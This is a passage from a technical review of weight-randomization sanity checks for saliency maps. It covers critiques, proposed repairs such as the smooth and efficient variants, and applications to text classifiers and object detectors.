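These results also don't overturn the earlier failures. In the designed tasks, Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with one whose weights were all random, so they did not test whether the map depends on the later layers. According to the theory of Nie and colleagues, the trained convolutional filters determine which parts of an image remain in the guided map. Fine-tuning could therefore have removed the baboon from the map by changing those filters, even if the map still did not depend on the layers above them.

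Single-object images also cannot explain all of the earlier evidence. Guided maps also hardly changed with the class when Khakzar and colleagues tested them on photographs that often contain several kinds of object. In the 2018 experiments, the gradient maps changed on the same images where the guided maps did not. If the correct maps for the trained and random networks had been nearly identical, an accurate gradient map should have stayed the same too. Binder and colleagues, however, suspect that noise made the gradient maps differ.

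Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug or explain a model using a method whose maps are independent of that model. They object that this requirement may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation meet it on the designed tasks.

### A different result when the image changes

Binder and colleagues begin their critique with a conflict between two tests. An occlusion test leaves the trained network unchanged and covers the parts of the image that a map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the network's score for the class should fall quickly.

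Binder and colleagues replaced 30 regions of each image, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy. Each region was 8 or 15 pixels wide. They ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Under weight randomization, guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods.

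*Hidden Monotonicity* reports both kinds of score for VGG16. The randomization column in the table gives the signed rank correlation between the maps before and after the last three layers were randomized, so a lower value means a larger change. For the other column, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour, 112 at a time, and plotted the drop in the class logit. The score is the area under that curve over the first 20 per cent of pixels, and a higher value is better.

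| Method | Correlation after randomization | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), layer 14 | 0.12 | 2.47 |
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 1.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| DeconvNet | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

SplitLRP at layer 7 is insensitive to the randomization but beats integrated gradients on the occlusion test, which measures how well a method finds pixels that affect the logit. LayerCAM does well on both tests, so there is no general trade-off between them. Guided backpropagation also beat integrated gradients on occlusion, with a score of 2.30 at an early layer, but it is missing from the randomization results. The occlusion comparison is not entirely fair to integrated gradients, because the researchers used occlusion scores on separate images to help choose the best layers for the other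 three methods. They calculated integrated gradients at the input, so they had no layer to choose.

### Why occlusion can't settle the dispute

Binder and colleagues concede two weaknesses of occlusion tests. Covering part of an image makes it unlike the training images, and the result depends on what replaces the covered region, for which there is no single correct choice.

*Hidden Monotonicity* illustrates both problems. A map of random numbers had an occlusion score of 1.59, higher than SplitLRP at layer 26 and Grad-CAM++ (1.25). A map that marked exactly the labelled object scored only 1.05. Random numbers cannot explain a network better than the outline of the object does. The random map probably scored higher because removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole picture, while removing a compact area leaves the rest intact.

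Zheng and colleagues propose a reason why the modified backpropagation methods can do well on occlusion tests and badly on randomization tests. In their account, these methods give high scores to the parts of the image that activate many units. Covering those parts disrupts the network's decision, but the scores need not depend on how the upper layers use the units.

This explanation also suggests that the occlusion test is too easy on the single-object images that worry Yona and Greenfeld. If a photograph shows only a cat, covering the cat lowers the "cat" score, even if the method would have produced the same map for "dog". A photograph with both animals would be a harder test, because the map for "cat" would have to identify regions whose removal lowers the "cat" score more than the "dog" score. A map that ignores the class cannot do this reliably.

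Binder and colleagues still consider occlusion the more relevant test because it is run on the trained network. Randomization replaces that network with an implausible one, and they see no clear connection between this test and any use of a well-trained model. But someone debugging a model doesn't know in advance that it is well trained, so it still matters whether the map depends on the weights.

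### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

To explain the conflict, Binder and colleagues point out that noisy methods have an advantage in the similarity scores, and that randomizing from the output down leaves part of the network intact. They write the partly randomized network as

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part, and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. Suppose $\phi$ computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ but never uses $x_3$. A correct map gives $x_3$ a score of zero whatever the upper weights are.

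Shared zeros of this kind can raise the absolute rank correlation considerably, as the black background did in the MNIST maps.

Binder and colleagues illustrated the effect on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12 with five random seeds and computing LRP maps. Facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick remained visible, while a lake's surface and an area of grass had low scores before and after randomization. The lake and the grass also had low scores in LRP maps that explained the activations at layer 12 without the layers above, so Binder and colleagues concluded that $\phi$ had already discarded these areas.

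The argument is sound for pixels that $\phi$ ignores completely, but the experiment doesn't establish that $\phi$ ignored the lake completely. A real $\phi$ usually responds a little to every part of the image, and random upper layers could amplify a small response. The evidence that $\phi$ ignored the lake also comes from LRP, the method whose reliability is in dispute. Changing the lake's pixels and measuring the activations at layer 12 would have been an independent check.

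The protection also disappears as the cascade reaches the input, because $\phi$ then contains no layers. It therefore can't justify a map that stays the same when every weight in the network is random.

### Skip connections

A skip connection in a ResNet adds the signal from before a layer to the layer's output, and randomizing the layer changes only one of these two terms. If a linear function is a good approximation of the layers above, the network's output is roughly

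$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

where $A$ comes through the randomized layer and $B$ through the skip connection. The map of a method that satisfies linearity is then the sum of a map for $A$, which changes, and a map for $B$, which does not.

Suppose the gradient is $(0.5,-0.5)$ through the layer and $(3,1)$ through the skip connection, for a total of $(3.5,0.5)$. If randomizing the layer changes its part to $(-0.5,0.5)$, the total becomes $(2.5,1.5)$. The new map has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the old one, and this high similarity is correct because the function has changed little.

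Binder and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-34. For three ImageNet images, all 1,000 logits before randomizing a single layer were significantly correlated with those after. When they randomized one convolutional layer near the output, the LRP map stayed largely the same. The stronger part of the map, which came through the skip connection, barely changed, while the weaker part from the randomized layer changed strongly.

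Skip connections are a good reason not to expect a large change when only one layer of a ResNet is random. The argument is weaker for the cascade, which randomizes the output layer first. The skip connections still carry their signals upwards, but random output weights then combine them, so the logits need not resemble the original ones. The argument also can't explain the results for VGG-16, which has no skip connections but produced some of the clearest failures.

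*GNN-VIEW* gives a more direct example. Its weather model has a connection from input to output that carries the value of the predicted quantity six hours earlier. Randomizing the weights doesn't change that part of the forecast, so a correct map should still show the earlier value as important.

### Large activations under random weights

The third argument about unchanged behaviour applies to any ReLU network. A unit with random weights still receives its inputs from the trained layer below, and the largest inputs will probably contribute most to its sum.

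Let $X_L$ be a set of large activations and $X_S$ a set of small ones, with every member of $X_L$ at least $K$ times as large as any member of $X_S$. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The weighted sum of each set is then also normal, and the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Binder and colleagues use this to bound the probability that the small activations contribute at least as much as the large ones, given that the large ones have a positive sum:

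$$P\le\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of activations in the two sets.

Take a layer with 1,000 activations in which each of the largest 100 is at least ten times as large as any of the smallest 400. Then $\gamma=\sqrt{400/100}=2$ and $K/\gamma=5$. The arctangent of 5 is about 1.373, so

$$P\le 0.5-\frac{1.373}{3.142}\approx 0.063$$

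The small activations overtake the large ones in at most about 6 per cent of such draws, even though there are four times as many small ones. With $K=2$ instead of 10, the bound would be 25 per cent, so the result is informative only when the two sets differ greatly in size.

The bound applies to total contributions, but the brightness of a region in a heatmap depends on the average contribution per position. For averages, the fraction inside the square root becomes its reciprocal. In the example, $\gamma$ becomes one half and the bound falls to about 1.6 per cent.

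Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities for the three architectures in their occlusion test, using typical activations over 1,000 ImageNet images, and found them rather low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30 per cent of activations were zero, and a zero activation contributes nothing, whatever the weights.

The theorem is about the size of a contribution, not its sign. Under random weights, the sum of the large activations is as likely to be negative as positive, so a region that supported the class may now count against it. A correct signed map should show this change, even if the region stays prominent in an absolute map. Binder and colleagues agree that the test conflicts with what a faithful map should do particularly strongly for absolute scores.

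Going from activations to saliency scores requires another assumption. If two inputs feed only one unit and both contribute positively, the one that contributes more must score at least as high as the other. Binder and colleagues prove that this holds for gradient times input, Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs) and one family of LRP rules.

Guided backpropagation doesn't generally have this property. Suppose two inputs have activations of 10 and 1 and weights of 1 and 3. Their contributions, activation times weight, are 10 and 3. But guided backpropagation multiplies the signal from the layer above by the weights alone, so the second input's score is three times the first's. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the method's insensitivity. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues with the largest and smallest active units also suggests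 that it doesn't.

When *Playing the network backward* compared paths, the distance between the trained and random calculations jumped as soon as one layer was random. This shows that the calculation as a whole changed, but it is compatible with the claim that part of the network's behaviour survives. Each path runs through every layer, so a change in the top layer can make the path probabilities very different even if the steps through the lower layers are exactly as likely as before.

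### A yes-or-no test

Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations. They would keep the sanity check, but use the similarity score only as a "binary test" of whether the explanations change, not to rank methods. This is close to the position of Adebayo and colleagues, who did not rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld accept the same basic requirement.

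A saliency map that fails the test because it does not depend on the upper layers cannot explain the network's choice between classes, but it may still show which parts of the image the lower layers respond to.

Zheng and colleagues give an example of how such a map might be useful. They applied guided backpropagation to image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the network choose an attacker's class whenever the image contains a certain trigger. They report that the maps highlighted the triggers from four kinds of attack. Showing that the maps reflect the backdoor would require comparing them with maps of the same images from a network without one. A conspicuous trigger could stand out in both, since guided backpropagation reproduces much of the image anyway.

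Passing the test shows only that a method meets a necessary condition for being good. If the test is taken literally, a small random change in every score would be enough to pass, so even a binary test needs a minimum amount of change.

Recent papers differ in how far they follow this reading. Sarpong and Commey take the strict view that a method is not explaining the model if its map does not change substantially when the weights are randomized. That is too strict when only a single layer beside a skip connection is randomized, because a correct map may barely change. It is more reasonable when the whole network is randomized.

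*Hidden Monotonicity* cites the critique by Binder and colleagues and calls the check a "complementary diagnostic tool", but still ranks methods by their scores. It claims that its methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, have substantially lower similarities than every baseline, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM, and takes this as a sign that they depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Its results support the claim for SSIM but not for rank correlation. Gradient SHAP had the lowest rank correlation, at 0.081, while the new methods ranged from 0.096 to 0.729.

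*GNN-VIEW* separately measures a method's "sensitivity" to the learned parameters, using randomization, and its "faithfulness" to the model's behaviour, using deletion. It compares both results with control conditions. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other without contradiction, and the user can decide which property the task requires.

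## Can the weight-randomization test be repaired?

The main attempt to repair the test is *Sanity Checks Revisited*, by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023). They accept that a saliency map should depend on the network's weights, but change how the test measures this. Their smooth version removes noise from the maps before comparing them, and their efficient version measures how complex the maps are instead of how similar. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) gives a longer account. Two of the four researchers, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

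### Averaging out the noise

In the original test, noise that differs between the trained and random networks makes their maps less alike, which favours noisy methods. The smooth version makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each copy, and averages the maps for each network before comparing them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_f(x+\eta_i),\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_{\hat f}(x+\eta_i)\Big),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

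Here $M_f$ is the map from the trained network, $M_{\hat f}$ is the map from the randomized one, and $\rho$ is a similarity score. As in the original test, a lower score is better for the method.

In the earlier example of a fixed outline with variance $s$ under noise with variance $n$, the two networks' maps had a correlation of $s/(s+n)$. If the noise is independent across copies, averaging over $N$ copies divides its variance by $N$, and the correlation becomes $s/(s+n/N)$. When the noise variance is nine times the outline variance, averaging over 50 copies raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.85, so the method can no longer pass the test just because noise masks a fixed outline.

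Hedström and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using SSIM as the similarity score. The smooth version of the test raised SSIM strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed it for guided backpropagation and LRP's $z^+$ rule. This supports the claim that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, or come from noise that this kind of averaging does not remove.

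They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. The results changed sharply up to 50 copies and little after that, so they recommend 50. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so a full cascade needs 17 maps per image in the original test and 850 in the smooth one. With integrated gradients at 20 steps per map, the smooth test needs 17,000 gradient calculations per image.

The user also has to choose the amount of noise, $\sigma$. (The 2024 paper gives $\sigma$ as 0.2 divided by the pixel range, but the SmoothGrad rule it follows multiplies 0.2 by the range.) Hedström and colleagues warn that these settings may be impossible to tune for some kinds of data, such as climate data.

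Averaging also turns the gradient map into a SmoothGrad map, so the smooth test no longer evaluates the plain gradient that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, and that removing it could make the evaluation unrepresentative.

The smooth test also fails to catch a method that returns only noise with a mean of zero. Such noise has no fixed outline, so $s$ and the correlation are both zero however many copies one averages, and the method still gets an almost perfect score.

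### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The efficient version compares only the trained network with a completely random one, so it needs just two maps per image. It also replaces the similarity score with a measure of each map's complexity:

1. Compute the trained network's map and sort its scores into $B$ bins, as in a histogram. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of pixels in bin $i$.
2. Calculate the entropy of the histogram, $\xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i$.
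3. Randomize all the weights, compute a new map and calculate its entropy, $\hat\xi$.
4. Report the relative rise:

$$q_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\hat\xi-\xi}{\xi}$$

With four bins, the entropy is 0 if all pixels fall into one bin and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ if they are spread evenly. A map with 70 per cent of its pixels in one bin and 10 per cent in each of the others has an entropy of 0.94. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly, the score is about 0.47. A positive score means the map became more complex, and a higher score is better.

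Hedström and colleagues expect complexity to rise after randomization because a random network spreads its class probabilities more evenly than a trained one, so a faithful map should also become less informative. The measure keeps the signs of the scores and needs no separate normalization. Pure noise also no longer scores well, because a method that returns fresh noise each time has about the same entropy before and after randomization, which gives it a score close to zero.

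However, a map can change completely without becoming more complex. A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so the maps $(9,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,9)$ have the same entropy. If randomization moves a highlight from a cat to a dog, the efficient score is zero.

Complexity can even fall when a method is working correctly. If the random weights leave every ReLU in one layer inactive, the true gradient is zero everywhere. All pixels are then in one bin and the score is −1, the lowest possible, although the blank map is correct.

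The complexity of a map is also only loosely related to the network's output. Multiplying a random network's output weights by 1,000 can turn nearly even class probabilities into near certainty. This multiplies the gradient map by 1,000 too, so the map's histogram keeps its shape if the bins scale with the range of its scores.

Another problem is that dividing by the original entropy lets methods with simple maps score higher. Entropy cannot exceed $\ln B$, which is 4.61 for the 100 bins Hedström and colleagues used. A method whose trained map has an entropy of 1 can therefore score up to 3.61, while one that starts at 3 can score at most 0.54. Hedström and colleagues consider the division an advantage because it accounts for each method's usual complexity. They also note that the size of the object in the picture can affect the score.

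The entropy also depends on the bins. The test uses 100, a number chosen by experiment after standard rules gave inconsistent results. If the bins run from a map's lowest score to its highest, a single extreme pixel can distort the entropy. Scores spread evenly between −1 and 1 have an entropy of 4.61, but if one pixel rises to 100, the others all fall into two bins and the entropy drops to about 0.69.

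### How the efficient version changed the rankings

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten saliency methods and a control that returned random numbers. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method came first on every task, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation, for instance, now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

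This reversal does not show that guided backpropagation reflects the whole network. Nie and colleagues found that randomizing VGG-16 brings back background that the trained network's guided map leaves out. Filling in a blank background spreads the pixels over more bins, so entropy would rise. The efficient score may therefore reflect the trained convolutional filters, even if the map ignores the layers above them.

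The random control ranked lower than it had in the original test, which is an improvement, but it did not always come last. In some settings LRP-$\epsilon$, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by a small margin. Since all three methods use the network and the control does not, their scores on the efficient test in those settings are weak evidence of whether they depend on the weights.

### Randomizing from the input up

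One possible repair is to change the order of the cascade and keep the same similarity score. Binder and colleagues suggested starting at the input, because this removes the large activations that survive when randomization starts at the output. In a ResNet, starting at the input also changes the signal that the skip connections carry upwards, since that signal has already passed through the randomized first layer.

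The network from the weight test, with two pixels and two hidden units, shows the difference. For the image $(1,2)$, the hidden units have activations of 1 and 3, and randomizing the output weights leaves both unchanged. If we randomize the hidden weights first and draw $(1,1)$ and $(2,-0.5)$, the activations become 3 and 1. The guided backpropagation map changes from $(12,-4)$ to $(4,4)$, so the two pixels now have equal scores. In the earlier example, randomizing the output weights first left the guided heatmap looking the same.

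There is little evidence from 2018 on this order. Adebayo and colleagues show a reversed cascade in an appendix figure, but they don't discuss it or give scores for it in the text. The software error that Sixt and colleagues later confirmed involved the early layers, so it may have affected this experiment from its first step.

Hedström and colleagues tested both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomizing a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to about 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The maps changed more when randomization started from the input. SSIM fell faster for every method, and the gaps between methods became smaller. Even the maps from guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomization started from the output, clearly changed.

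The effect on rankings is less clear. According to the main text of the 2024 paper, the order influences how the test ranks methods, but according to its supplement, the order affects the rankings only slightly.

They also used LRP-$\epsilon$ to explain both an intermediate layer and the output layer. Randomizing the first layer changed both explanations, while randomizing the last layer changed only the output's explanation, and by less. The intermediate layer's explanation could not have changed in the second case, because its activations don't depend on the last layer, so the difference in how much the output's explanation changed is more informative.

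The reversed order has a serious drawback because starting at the input makes the test less able to detect the fault that the 2018 experiments exposed. Once the first layer is random, a map can change even if the method doesn't depend on any layer above it. Guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early layers, so it should do better on the test when these are randomized first. Testing whether a map can explain the choice between classes still requires randomizing the upper layers while the lower ones keep their trained weights.

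For some methods, the order in which layers are randomized makes little difference. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining how far apart a network places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. In both orders, the maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomized, and their rank correlations with the original maps were low. The method hides parts of the input and uses only the network's response, so it has no backward pass in which the influence of the upper layers could disappear.

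### Are the repaired tests more reliable?

Hedström and colleagues had no correct maps to check against, so they evaluated the tests by their consistency. They used MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and others had developed, to add noise either to the images or to the network's weights. A reliable test should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order when the noise is minor, but give different scores and rank the methods lower when it is severe.

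These requirements produce four values between 0 and 1, and their average is the test's reliability score. Hedström and colleagues calculated the score for four groups of saliency methods on each task, using five disturbances and three repetitions. The table shows the average over the four groups.

| Images and network | Original test | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
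| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The efficient version was best in nine of the 16 combinations of task and group, and the smooth version was best in the other seven. In eight of the 16, however, the original test beat one of the two versions. The only large average gain was on MNIST. On ImageNet, the differences between the averages were smaller than the typical variation between repetitions, which was about 0.04 to 0.05. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant and that none of the tests is close to perfectly reliable.

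This evaluation provides no evidence about the order of randomization. MetaQuantus requires a single score for each image, so Hedström and colleagues used completely random networks for the original and smooth tests too. When every layer is random, it doesn't matter which was randomized first. They acknowledge that bottom-up randomization needs further empirical study.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a complexity score could respond consistently to disturbances but still be zero when a highlight moves from one object to another. A stronger evaluation of the tests would use saliency methods whose dependence on the weights is known in advance. It could include a method that ignores the network, another that uses only its lower layers, and the true gradient of a linear model, then check whether each test distinguishes them.

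### Removing what should stay the same

Binder and colleagues made two other suggestions, which keep the similarity score but limit what it compares. They wanted to avoid penalizing a method for correctly showing the parts of a network's behaviour that randomization leaves unchanged.

One proposed repair is to compare only the pixels to which the network responds. These are the pixels that get non-zero scores when an explanation method is applied to the activations of an intermediate layer. Suppose a map changes from $(5,3,1,0,0,0)$ to $(1,3,5,0,0,0)$, and the lower layers do not respond to the last three pixels. The rank correlation over the first three pixels is −1 because their order is reversed, but including the three shared zeros raises it to 0.74.

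The difficulty is deciding which pixels to leave out. Identifying them requires a saliency method, and any error in that method would affect the test of another method. Real networks also tend to respond at least weakly to most pixels, so someone has to choose a threshold. A safer way to find ignored pixels would be to alter them and check whether the intermediate activations change.

The other suggestion is to separate the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections. In the earlier example, the complete maps had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Without the skip connection's part, only $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$ remain. Their similarity is −1, which shows the map did respond to the randomized layer.

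This calculation relies on the same linear approximation as before. A deep ResNet also has many skip connections, so the part to remove depends on which layers are random. The result describes only part of the map a user would see. Binder and colleagues did not develop either suggestion into a finished test. They warned that both are hard to define formally or must be adapted to individual architectures, so the test would lose its generality.

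### Which versions do later studies use?

Researchers have not agreed on a single replacement for the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, groups the smooth version under the same metric as randomization from the top, from the bottom and of the whole network.

The efficient version appeals to researchers partly because it takes little compute. *REPEAT* (2024) uses it for that reason, but applies it to estimates of an explanation's uncertainty instead of to the explanation itself. The original justification does not automatically apply to these estimates. A random network could make every pixel about equally uncertain, which would narrow the histogram and could lower its entropy.

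*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for satellite and aerial images, also uses the efficient version but shortens its name to that of the original test. This could confuse readers, because a high score is good in the efficient version and bad in the original. The paper also uses SSIM to compare the maps for two different classes, so noisy methods can still benefit in that comparison.

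*Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, because image structure and large activations can survive when layers are randomized starting from the output. That objection is to the randomization, so it applies to any similarity score, including the absolute rank correlation and HOG scores that the paper keeps. The paper also reports results for a completely random network, which does more to address the problem because no trained layer remains.

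*GNN-VIEW* keeps the pairwise similarity between maps and also compares the maps with the input. It uses a statistical test, paired by forecast target, to check whether the similarities differ. The pattern held for both 50 random targets and the 50 with the largest prediction errors. Neither the smooth nor the efficient score alone can show that two maps are alike only because both copy the input.

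## Do the findings hold beyond image classifiers?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from networks that assign one label to a photograph or a digit. Researchers have also run the randomization tests on networks that classify text, find objects, play video games and estimate the date of climate maps. Each time they had to decide again which weights to randomize, what counts as a feature and how to compare two saliency maps.

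### One score per word

A text classifier splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of several hundred numbers, and passes these lists through its layers. Gradient methods therefore give a score to every entry of every embedding. Readers cannot interpret single entries, so researchers combine them into one score per token. If $e$ is a token's embedding and $g$ the gradient with respect to it, two common choices are

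$$\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g\cdot e = \sum_k g_k e_k$$

The first score, the norm of the gradient, is never negative. The second multiplies the gradient by the input entry by entry and sums the results, so it can be positive or negative. Suppose the embedding is $(1,-2)$ and randomization changes the gradient from $(3,1)$ to $(-1,-3)$. The norm is about 3.16 before and after, but the second score rises from 1 to 5. The choice of score alone can therefore determine whether a map appears to have changed.

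Embeddings also make it harder to decide what to randomize, because they are both learned weights and inputs. Randomizing them replaces the values that some saliency methods multiply by, but leaving them unchanged keeps part of what the network has learned.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook AI ran the cascade on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Their cascade ended at BERT's lowest transformer layer, leaving the embeddings unchanged. For each network, they computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by $x-\bar{x}$.

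On images, the version without the multiplier looked random from the third step of the cascade, while the version with it still showed the object and had an SSIM about twice as high. On text, both versions changed at the first step, and their median cosine similarity to the original maps was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that embeddings contain no visible outline for the multiplier to add to the map, and that positive and negative scores cancel out when the entries are added up.

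They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. The comparison is uneven because it uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The typical Spearman correlation, which they also report, fell to about zero on both networks as soon as the output layer was randomized. The difference is that the multiplied image map still looks like the photograph, while a row of coloured words has no shape to preserve.

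The text correlations also varied more from one random draw to the next. Short sentences would explain this, because they give few scores to compare. For two unrelated sets of $n$ scores, the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 0.41 for seven tokens and 0.004 for 50,000 pixels. A single sentence can therefore give a high or low similarity by chance, and these results come from at most ten examples.

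The same paper replaced the image network's ReLUs with softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, and its max pooling with LogSumExp, $\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$, both of which are smooth. Softplus already has a slope of 0.27 at $z=-1$, where a ReLU's slope is zero, so the gradient no longer jumps when a unit switches on. These replacements greatly lowered infidelity, which is the squared error when the map is used to predict how the output changes after a small perturbation of the input.

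This makes the maps better predictors of small changes, but it does not show that any method would get a different result in the randomization test. Infidelity also depends on the size of the outputs. Multiplying every logit and every score by 1,000 multiplies infidelity by a million without changing the pattern in the map. This dependence may explain part of infidelity's rise during the image cascade, from 2.8 to more than 12 million at one step.

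### Trained, retrained and untrained text classifiers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, with four pretrained transformers and four tasks. Three of the tasks were to judge the sentiment of financial headlines, single review sentences and whole film reviews. The fourth was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Each classifier was a transformer encoder with two fully connected layers on top.

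Their "untrained" classifier had random weights only in those two layers, so the test resembles the first steps of a cascade. They also trained a second classifier from different starting weights in the same two layers, to show how similar two maps are when both networks have learned the task.

They measured the similarity of two maps by dividing the number of tokens in both top quarters by the number in at least one. Two unrelated maps would score about 14 per cent. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of transformer and task.

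| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

For the three gradient-based methods, a trained classifier's map resembled an untrained classifier's almost as much as it resembled another trained classifier's. KernelSHAP, which blanks out sets of tokens and records the effect on the output, distinguished trained from untrained classifiers in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the remaining combination, the untrained classifier seems to have predicted the same class for every text.

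The result for integrated gradients seems to conflict with the BERT result, where randomizing the output layer alone was enough to change the map. Much of the difference probably comes from how the scores were combined. Zafar and colleagues used the norm, which discards signs and depends heavily on how strongly the unchanged encoder responds to each token. They chose it because it better identified influential tokens on the trained network. In 46 of 48 comparisons, they had to remove fewer top-ranked tokens to change the prediction with the norm than with the signed sum. However, the maps made with the norm hardly changed when layers were randomized.

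Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods fail both tests, but these figures do not fully support that conclusion. They call the two trained classifiers almost functionally equivalent because they agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of predictions, but two classifiers can predict the same label from different words. For one positive review sentence, the gradient's top tokens included "substance" and "coloring" for the first classifier and "heart" and "suspense" for the second. They acknowledge that reviews often contain several words that support the same label, so both maps could be right.

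They also count it as a failure that the methods beat random scores at finding influential tokens in untrained classifiers. For BERT on review sentences, the untrained classifier's prediction changed after 26 per cent of tokens were replaced in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49 per cent in random order. But an untrained network's output still depends on its input, and an accurate method should find the tokens that affect it. The result does show that a good score on this test is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

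Later studies reused the two tests with mixed results. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP, the top sentences of trained and untrained classifiers overlapped less than the top tokens did in 10 of 12 cases. In one example the top sentences did not overlap at all, but this is weak evidence, because in a text of eight sentences the top quarter contains only two, and two random pairs have no sentence in common more than half the time. With integrated gradients, the advantage of sentences over tokens did not extend to the comparison with untrained classifiers.

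*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) used attention-based scores and a training procedure meant to make explanations more stable. Explanations from pairs of trained classifiers had overlaps of 0.41 to 0.56, compared with 0.12 to 0.28 when one of the pair was untrained, as expected if explanations depend on what the network has learned. All these studies used classifiers built on transformer encoders, so they provide little evidence about models that generate text.

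### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels what is inside. Each detection therefore has a class score and four numbers for the edges of the box, and each of these outputs can have its own saliency map. The pixels a detector uses to classify something as a person may differ from those it uses to locate the person's left edge.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They randomized the weights from the last layers backwards and compared maps from guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each. They measured SSIM for the class maps but relied mainly on six visual criteria, such as whether the random detector's map looked like an edge drawing. Each criterion was worth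 1 or −1, with an extra point if at least one was positive, for a maximum of 7. The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the basic ones.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. They also give a simpler explanation for guided backpropagation's perfect score on EfficientDet-D0. This detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove and behaves like the plain gradient, and its score therefore reflects the gradient's performance.

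The low score on Faster R-CNN has a different cause from the failures on image classifiers. With random weights, the detector's guided maps showed a checkerboard pattern instead of the object. The pattern shifted across the image as the weights changed, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards resembled each other. Example maps for the edges of the boxes showed the same failure. On SSD512 with random weights, the maps looked like edge drawings but highlighted things other than the person whose detection they were meant to explain.

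For the label randomization test, the researchers trained one detector on sonar images of marine debris. They randomized the classes and added noise to the box coordinates, because otherwise the detector could still have learned where objects are. No method failed, but for some objects the maps differed only in texture and in the size of the scores.

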